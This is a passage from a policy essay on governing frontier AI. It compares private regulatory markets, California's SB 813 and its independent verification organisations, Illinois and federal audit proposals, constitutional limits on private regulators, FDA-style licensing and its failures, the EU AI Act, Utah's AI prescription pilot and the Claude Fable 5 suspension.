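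The democratic objection is that value judgments are hard to separate from technical ones. Hadfield and Clark's examples of government goals include a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable disparate impact" on protected groups. A private regulator that decides which disparities are justifiable is settling a question that voters argue about. A numerical goal gives the regulator less discretion. Hadfield and Clark answer that governments keep control through the licence, since a regulator has to show that it meets the public goal. They also accept that regulatory markets won't suit every case.

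Licensing private regulators and judging them by their safety records may not suit frontier AI, because the harms that worry governments most are rare. Suppose the companies under a careful regulator have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lax one have a 5 per cent chance. After three years, the careful regulator has a 97 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lax one has an 86 per cent chance. A licensing agency that compared their records would probably see no difference, although a catastrophe is five times as likely under the lax regulator. The agency would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, but the case for using private regulators assumes that governments lack the expertise to do that.

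The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If a private body overlooked violations, the government could revoke its authorisation, and every developer it had certified would lose the protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

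Ball's scheme is voluntary for developers, which answers part of the democratic objection. But it affects people who have no chance to opt in. Someone hurt by a misused model would lose a claim against the developer because of an arrangement between the developer and its certifier.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the independent verification organisation (IVO) as a middle course, sponsored California's SB 813. An early version of the bill resembled Ball's plan. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified models against their own approved plans for reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable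 care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

### The chain in California

SB 813 stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025, and some accounts describe it as having failed. However, LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that senators revived it the following January and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. By then legislators had removed most of its mechanisms.

The bill lost its presumption of reasonable care in January. In June, it still included a seven-member state commission that would write safety standards for AI. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Hadfield and Clark make a similar complaint about governments in general. In August, legislators removed the commission and the state standards, leaving only a credential for verifiers.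 BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the removal.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has California's Government Operations Agency decide who receives that credential. The agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The legislature can take this power back by passing another law. But Majone's defence of delegation assumed a narrow goal set in statute, and SB 813 sets no safety goal for AI models. Its criteria for verifiers are also loose. For example, the agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", but it can decide for itself how much is sufficient.

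The public also has less say in the agency's work than the industry does. The agency must set up working groups on standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults consumer groups and trade unions only "as appropriate". The June version would have given civil society and workers one seat each on the commission.

Designation by the agency gives an IVO official recognition and considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe. The IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods in its application, and the law doesn't require any public body to say how dangerous a model is allowed to be. The agency can end the designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

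The agency may have trouble discovering such faults. Every IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature, but it need only summarise its methods and describe changes to its governance, funding and application. The report doesn't have to include what the IVO found in any model, so an IVO could clear a dangerous model and still file a complete report.

The developer holds most of the power in its relationship with the IVO. SB 813 expressly says that no company has to hire an IVO to develop or deploy AI in California. A developer that wants an assessment can choose the IVO and pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law gives the IVO no right to see a model or enter an office, so its access depends on what the developer agrees to. The developer does have some incentive to take part, because a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in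 a later lawsuit.

The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider class of auditors, those who check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out such audits from 2029, and they must give their report to the audited company. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But members of the public who never see the report are unlikely to know of any misconduct. An IVO's assessment of a model's dangers may not fall under these rules, since it isn't necessarily an audit of internal controls.

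California voters therefore have the most control over who may call itself an IVO, much less over whether an IVO examines a particular model, and almost none over what happens if it finds a fault.

Newsom shortened the timetable by executive order on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and an opening date of 1 December 2027 for the auditor registry. SB 813 and AB 1405 had allowed the agency until January 2028 for the criteria and January 2029 for the registry. The order binds only the agency, so the ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029.

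### The November recommendations

The same order asked the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives that date for the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Newsom released it in Washington two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Hadfield as one of four outside experts. The report's recommendations are much closer to a regulatory market than SB 813 is.

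Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, and large developers would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures and send their unredacted findings to state regulators. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. The experts also asked the state to consider assigning IVOs to evaluations itself, so that developers would no longer choose who examined them.

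Together these changes would restore public control where SB 813 gives it up. A public body would set the standard, the developer could not avoid the test, and the state would see the result and decide how to respond. Officials could order the developer to halt a model at once if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

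None of this is law unless the legislature passes it, and SB 813 shows how much of a bill can be cut in that process. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

### Illinois, Congress and the White House

California has regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Illinois legislators took nearly the opposite approach in SB 315, which they passed in May 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators that July, SB 315 would require developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needed. The auditor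 would have to follow generally accepted auditing standards, although the analysis quotes business groups as saying that comprehensive standards for AI audits don't yet exist. Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass if it followed that framework and met the bill's other requirements. In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that would go further. Twice a year, licensed IVOs would assess whether large frontier developers had adequate frameworks and complied with the Act. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, review their findings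 and refer cases to the Attorney General.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is a voluntary promise and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court could enforce it, so a company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

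| Arrangement | Mandatory or voluntary | Who designates the verifier | Who selects and pays | Who receives the report | Sanctions or other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers and for auditors seeking IVO status | Government Operations Agency | Developer | Not specified for individual assessments; the agency and legislature get an annual report on the IVO's methods and independence | Agency can suspend or end the designation |
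| California AB 1405 | Registration mandatory for auditors from 2029; audits not required | Government Operations Agency keeps the registry | Company being audited | Company being audited | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Binds the state agency only | Same agency, on earlier deadlines | No change | No change | Creates no enforceable rights |
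| California's November recommendations | Mandatory for large developers, if enacted | State licenses IVOs | Developer, unless the state decides to assign evaluations | State regulators, unredacted | Loss of an IVO's licence; emergency shutdown of a model |
| Illinois SB 315, as passed by the legislature | Mandatory each year for large frontier developers | No separate designation; auditors must follow accepted auditing standards | Developer | Attorney general and emergency management agency have access; the public gets a summary | Auditor must list material deviations from the law |
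| Draft Great American AI Act | Mandatory twice a year for large frontier developers, if enacted | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Loss of an IVO's licence; referral to the Attorney General |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not fixed by law | Not fixed by law | Not fixed by law | No legal sanction |

### The objection to fragmented state rules

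A developer that sells one model across the country could face a different set of audits in each state. Illinois would call for an annual check of compliance with its law, California might soon call for continuous testing by IVOs it had licensed, and Congress could add two audits a year. BSA told California legislators that even the amended SB 813 was "premature" because it created a framework for one state.

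The shortage of auditors is probably a more serious problem than the cost to the largest developers, since an audit is cheap compared with training a frontier model. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said the field lacked the resources for complex audits. If they are right, qualified testers who repeat a check for another state have less time to examine models that nobody has tested. But the groups also complained that AI auditors had no professional standards, so someone still has to write the first set.

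SB 813 partly addresses the objection. It directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept reports companies have prepared for substantially similar requirements. According to Mondaq's note, acceptance isn't automatic, so a company would still have to compare the two sets of requirements and fill any gaps.

Hadfield and Clark suggested another solution, in which one private regulator would hold licences from many governments and sell each company a single service. That would work well if the governments wanted similar results. If Illinois and California disagreed about how much risk to accept, the regulator would have to apply two standards, and the company would still have to meet both. It is reasonable to accept some of that disagreement so that each state's voters can decide. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework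 or treat it as a minimum, but a federal minimum would let other states add requirements, which the industry wants to avoid.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

If a law made an IVO's verdict binding, a developer that failed would have good reason to challenge the law in court. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress can delegate some of that power to a federal agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have been more suspicious when Congress gives private parties power over each other.

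In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules could have interests that conflicted with those of the competitors who had to obey them.

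Congress rewrote the scheme so that boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the new law because the producers were subordinate to the commission.

A dispute over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, tested what counts as a private body. A 2008 law required Amtrak and a federal regulator to jointly write performance standards, which affected the freight companies whose tracks Amtrak uses. The freight companies argued that Amtrak was a private business. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose because the government controlled it closely. The following year, an appeals court decided that the law was still unfair because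 Amtrak had a commercial interest in the rules. In 2018 the same court removed a clause that allowed an arbitrator to side with Amtrak against the regulator, and let the rest of the scheme stand.

Horse racing is the closest comparison to a mandatory IVO scheme. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of drafting national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rules that were consistent with the statute. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck this down because the FTC could not change a rule it disagreed with. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. The Sixth Circuit then upheld the amended law, and the Eighth Circuit declined to block it. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking process but objected to the law's enforcement, because the private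 body could investigate and punish people without enough supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three courts' decisions on the amended law and told them to reconsider, so their reasoning shows what judges may worry about but is not binding.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could rely on a private company's estimates when collecting money from telecommunications companies. The money subsidises phone and internet services. The private company estimates how much the programme will need, and the FCC uses its figures to set the contributions. The challengers argued that the private company was in effect setting a tax. The Court disagreed because the FCC appointed the company's board, could revise its figures and kept the final decision.

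All these cases concern Congress. A state scheme would have to satisfy the state's constitution and the federal guarantee of due process, and state courts have their own tests. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for eradicating boll weevils. The court considered eight factors, including whether a state agency reviewed the foundation's actions, whether the people affected had a voice in them, and whether the foundation's leaders had a financial interest in the outcome.

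### Would a mandatory IVO scheme survive?

If Congress banned the release of any large model until a licensed IVO had tested it, the law would be fairly safe if the IVO only reported its results and an agency decided whether to allow the release. The IVO would then be doing roughly what the private company did for the FCC. Federal workplace safety rules also provide a long-standing precedent, as they require some kinds of equipment to be approved by a private laboratory that the government recognises.

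The law would be harder to defend if the IVO's refusal were final. The developer would argue that Congress had let a private organisation decide whether it could do business. The government would reply that the IVO was applying a rule, not making one. That would be convincing if an agency had set the test, such as refusing at least 999 out of 1,000 requests for help with a certain kind of attack. It would be much less convincing if the law said only that a model must be "adequately safe", because the IVO would then have to make the rule. A right of appeal to an agency that could examine the evidence afresh would solve much of this problem.

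Unlike the coal producers of 1936, an IVO doesn't compete with the companies it judges. But if one frontier developer owned part of an IVO, or supplied most of its income, a rival that failed the IVO's tests could make an argument much like the one that succeeded in *Carter Coal*.

Letting private bodies punish companies is another risk. Hadfield and Clark propose private regulators that could write requirements, monitor companies and penalise them, which is close to the combination that troubled the Fifth Circuit. The draft Great American AI Act avoids this by leaving enforcement to the Attorney General, and California's recommendations give state officials the power to shut down a model.

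The legally safest design therefore lets an agency revise the IVOs' tests and overrule their verdicts. To use those powers well, the agency would need staff who understood frontier models about as well as the IVOs did. Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators because they thought governments could not keep enough such people. Without such staff, an agency might satisfy a court by approving whatever the IVOs sent it, but the public would have little more control over the verdicts than if the agency could not change them.

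## Licensing boards: permission before deployment

An independent verification organisation usually reports on a model and leaves others to act on the report. A licensing board decides whether the model may be deployed, so the public depends on its judgement and a slow decision delays the developer.

### From application to appeal

A licensing law has to state who needs a licence. In 2023 a White House executive order set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a licensing law could use a similar threshold. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) objected that this threshold was just above the largest model then in use, so it covered no model in use, and that risk depends heavily on where people use a model. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with AI systems that affect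 more than a million people, though they accept that a start-up could do serious harm with software that scores students. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but people have more reason to accept it if the companies just above and below it did not set it.

The board also needs a standard. Malgieri and Pasquale would make a provider show that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable, but somebody still has to decide how accurate it must be. Voters can punish a legislature that sets the acceptable level of risk badly. If the board sets that level while it is considering an application, the applicant may suspect that the board chose it to get the answer it wanted.

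According to AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, a manufacturer must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and must submit its study design, its animal data and the lead investigator's qualifications. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) adds that the company and the FDA agree on a test protocol, and that the agency has a statutory right to see trial results and patient data. Without those rules, a company could submit only the trials that went well.

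The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose months of testing cannot show whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. The model stays off the market if the developer bears the burden, but goes on sale if the board does. Malgieri and Pasquale put the burden on the developer, noting that developers often have far more resources than the authorities that monitor them.

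The board should give reasons for its decisions, and the law should specify what happens if it misses its deadline. Under the US drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period, so an overworked agency let drugs through by default. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and a new drug now stays off the market until the agency approves it, so overwork at the agency delays drugs instead.

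A board can also attach conditions to a licence. It might license a model for hospitals but not for the general public, or require the developer to report every successful jailbreak within a day. Conditions make hard cases easier because the board no longer has to choose between a ban and unrestricted sale. But the board could also use them to favour some developers, so it should publish the conditions and explain why one developer's are lighter than another's.

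If licences expire, the board can require the developer to prove its case again at renewal, or it can extend the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Extension by default takes less work, but it gives the board little incentive to closely examine a product that already has millions of users. Review is more difficult when models change between renewals.

Suspending a licence hurts people who have come to rely on the product. Malgieri and Pasquale cite Italy's privacy regulator, which blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika in 2023. They think the regulator was right to act, but the blocks distressed many users. A board needs the power to act immediately in an emergency, and it should have to explain its decision soon afterwards.

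The last step is an appeal, which usually ends in court. A refused applicant can normally appeal, but the people an approved model might harm often cannot. If only developers can appeal, the board risks a lawsuit by refusing a model but not by approving one, which gives it a reason to lean towards approval.

### The Food and Drug Administration

Advocates of AI licensing cite the FDA more than any other precedent. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007), the draft introduction to a history of the agency, calls the FDA the gatekeeper of the American drug market because no company may market a prescription drug until the agency has declared it safe and effective for its intended uses. Few agencies can block a product before it goes on sale, though many can fine a company or seize its goods. Because drug companies make most of their profit in the United States, the FDA's veto influences research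 worldwide.

The FDA's veto comes from statute, but Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that the agency owes much of its power to its reputation. The public has generally seen it as scientifically accurate and protective of patients, while drug companies and doctors have seen it as fiercer. The best-known source of this reputation is the thalidomide case. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, declined to approve the sedative because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1962. A company that expects the FDA to find a flaw and the public to believe it has good reason to run better trials before it applies.

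Carpenter thinks, then, that legal authority works partly because of sociological legitimacy. He argues it is plausible that a powerful agency in a democracy should have a reputation for trust and expertise, so he doesn't find its authority suspect for depending on one. An AI board would have its veto from the first day but, like Shapiro's courts, would have to earn that reputation.

*Regulating by Repute*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, treats Carpenter's history as an answer to scholars who think regulators are bound to fail through capture, monopoly or excessive procedure. Officials who care about their agency's reputation have a reason to resist the industry, but the same motive can make them too cautious. When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims are easy to identify, whereas patients who die waiting for a useful one may never know it existed. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*,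 a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, reads the same history as a story of regulators who entrenched and extended their power.

The FDA also has help from doctors and insurers that an AI board would lack. Patients need a doctor to get most drugs, and the AI Now Institute points out that doctors and insurers can reject a drug that the agency approved too readily, but anyone with a bank card can subscribe to a frontier model. The institute also criticises the FDA's funding, because companies pay fees that support the reviews of their own products and the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies.

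### The product, the trial and the endpoint

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell ask whether frontier AI would suit "approval regulation", in which the government requires experiments and makes a licence depend on them. They conclude that a simple copy of this approach would fit badly, because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the harms can spread, and many companies share the work of building and deploying a system. They do not rule out approval regulation, and think regulators could learn from other AI rules and better testing methods.

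A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose, and every tablet is the same. An AI developer could seek a license for a trained model, the model together with its safeguards, or a finished application such as a hospital's prescribing assistant. After Claude Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, Anthropic did not change the model but added a separate program to detect the reported jailbreak, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). A licensing law would have to specify whether such an addition creates a new product. AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications best. For the underlying models, where nobody can list all the possible harms in advance, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk.

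Another difficulty is that trial results generalise less well for AI models than for drugs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack and all of them fail, the same limit applies only to attempts like the testers' own. Real attackers will try other methods. One patient's liver failure doesn't make liver failure more likely in other patients, but an attacker who succeeds can publish the method, which may then work for nearly everyone.

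Drug regulators check whether a drug works against an agreed endpoint, which is the result a trial measures, such as whether patients live longer. The AI Now Institute notes that this task is comparatively simple, whereas developers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test. For catastrophic risks, testers can't wait for the real outcome, so they have to measure a substitute, such as how well a model answers questions that a weapons designer would need to answer. Substitutes can mislead, as they have in medicine. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial reported in 1989 showed that two of the drugs raised the death rate. Testers can't safely run an equivalent trial on a model that might help someone build a weapon.

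Licensing is easier to justify for particular uses, such as reading medical scans, than for a general-purpose model. A board could still require frontier models to pass specified tests, but it would have to tell the public clearly that a licence means only that the model passed those tests, not that it is safe.

### Three licensing failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, and a programme set up at Boeing in 2009 gave the company a large role. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

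In September 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of these representatives said they perceived undue pressure.

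The FAA had a standard and kept the final decision, but the licence failed because the agency relied on Boeing employees to tell it what the tests showed. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over who could represent it and banned companies from interfering with those representatives. An AI board could easily become as dependent on a developer if the developer's engineers were the only people who understood a new model well enough to test it.

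The second failure involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In the European Union, many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body. Governments designate these organisations, which are often private, to assess products. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's quality system. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone, and the authorities took the implants off the market. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

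The French breast implant maker PIP had deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and a French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013. But TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and had never examined the implants or the business records. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. The failure was in supervision after approval, and EU rules adopted that year require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. An AI board could do much better at little cost by running unannounced tests on the version of a model that customers are using.

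In North Carolina, six of the eight members of the State Board of Dental Examiners were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling people who were not dentists, and who were undercutting dentists' prices, to stop offering teeth whitening. State law did not say that whitening counted as dentistry, and nobody in the state government had reviewed the letters. The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of suppressing competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a board controlled by active members of the market it regulates is immune from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

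The licence failed because incumbents had widened the requirement to cover their rivals. The same could happen if engineers from the three largest AI developers decided whether a cheap rival model needed approval. Excluding industry experts entirely would make the FAA's problem worse, since the board would understand less of what it was told. A sensible compromise is to take evidence from insiders but give votes only to people with no financial stake in the result.

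### The case for licensing AI

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences where necessary. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* backed a tiered version in which the most capable models would face the strictest scrutiny. By July 2024, the AI Now Institute considered any enforcement before release a distant prospect.

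Malgieri and Pasquale make the fullest argument for licensing. They argue that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that lawsuits take so long that the damage may be done before a court sets a precedent. Regulators who wait must also either leave a harmful product in use or take it away from people who depend on it, as in Italy. Licensing makes it unlawful to deploy a high-risk system until its provider has justified it.

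Malgieri and Pasquale would also license particular uses of a technology. Researchers have found, for example, that small tremors in how people move a computer mouse may be an early sign of Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a health provider draw that inference to help the patient, but forbid a company from drawing it to discriminate.

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, uses company law to argue for licensing. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and society accepts this because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay for the harm that companies do. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so the piece concludes that only licensing and other controls in advance will work. This is persuasive for catastrophic harms but much less so for ordinary ones, because a court can compensate,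 for example, a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool.

The most ambitious current proposal is the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal released as a framework on 1 October 2026 but has not introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, while smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. Having Congress vote on individual companies would give each charter strong democratic backing, but also invite companies to lobby for their own charters and against their rivals'. Charters would last ten years, which is a long time in this field. OpenAI released its first GPT model less than ten years ago, in 2018.

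The FRONTIER Act is more modest. Like the draft Great American AI Act it grew out of, it would license the assessors, not the models. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July. He hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

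Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government would bear the burden of proof, and a model would go on sale unless officials acted in time. The bill would probably have prevented the order Anthropic received in June.

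Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and some members of both parties support rules for frontier developers. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, because a Republican president can veto it.

### Objections and replies

Licences favour large companies. Suppose tests, lawyers and delay cost each applicant $20 million. That is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. AI Now Institute is broadly sympathetic to the FDA, but calls the agency a clear example of regulation that hinders competition. Malgieri and Pasquale would start licensing with the largest companies and put lighter duties on smaller ones, but would not exempt a small company whose product is dangerous. Free testing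 in a public laboratory might help such a company more than a lower standard would.

It is also reasonable to be suspicious when industry leaders ask for licensing, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2023. A company can sincerely want rules that also hurt its competitors, so their support doesn't prove that licensing is a bad idea. But it is a good reason to keep them from deciding who needs a licence, and to fund the board from a general levy or taxes so that its income doesn't depend on pleasing particular applicants.

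Some critics say that a board cannot license AI when experts don't agree on what a safe model is. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom the AI Now Institute cites, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Licensing AI might likewise produce the knowledge a board needs. But Congress required drug companies to prove safety in 1938 and effectiveness only in 1962, and an AI board is unlikely to have 24 years to improve its standard. Because its first tests would be weak, some of its first decisions would be wrong.

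Open-weight models are harder for a board to control. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A board could refuse permission to publish, but it cannot effectively suspend the licence once the files are public. It also has no authority over foreign developers who publish abroad. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. If that is correct, keeping Fable 5 off the market did little to keep this ability from attackers. A licensing law could still cover the cloud companies that run large models for paying customers, which would reach most ordinary users but miss the determined attackers the law is mainly meant to stop.

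In the United States, developers would also argue that a licence restricts free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare it to a parade permit, which limits when and where people march without judging their message. The comparison is imperfect, since a refused model may never go on sale. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that requiring an export licence for encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing and never settled the question. A test of whether a model helps people build weapons would be easier to defend than a test of its political opinions. Licensing can be used to control political content, as in China, where rules from 2023 require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and to uphold "core socialist values" in what they generate.

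### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of most such systems do the assessment themselves, so it isn't a licence. An outside certifier, called a notified body, has to take part for some biometric systems, and for AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. General-purpose models don't need a notified body's certificate, so a frontier developer can release one in Europe without prior approval.

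An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed these duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. That is a fair reason, but developers will also have noticed that lawmakers can postpone a deadline.

In 2023, Malgieri and Pasquale called the draft Act's approach "timid". They wanted public authorisation of a wider range of systems, with at least a summary of each provider's justification open to public scrutiny. They also conceded that standards bodies, which have an important role under the Act, were not yet equipped to judge questions of civil rights.

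### Utah's prescription pilot

In medicine, some AI systems are starting to do work that the law reserves for licensed people. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a private company, handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, and doctors would review the output for the first 250 patients. The state allowed the pilot through an agreement that temporarily relaxes its usual rules for Doctronic.

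The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* resembles a cautious conditional licence. It has three phases and bars the software from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. It also admitted that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In May the office considered also requiring access to each patient's existing health records.

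Five months of results show how the evidence might support a wider licence. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed six or seven that a doctor would not have approved without changes. Some of those disagreements may have been trivial, and doctors also disagree with one another. But the sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, which is uncomfortably close to the FAA's reliance on Boeing to help certify its own aircraft. The state has started an independent review and would be wise to finish it before letting the software work alone.

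### Was the Fable 5 suspension a licence?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that a US official confirmed the order's source, and calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. The order remained unpublished. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it, and identifies the 2018 export control statute as the most likely legal authority.

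That statute lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security says officials have regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. An order as broad as Anthropic's was unprecedented. The statute is also poorly suited to a jailbreak that exposed software flaws, though outsiders cannot judge this properly without seeing the order.

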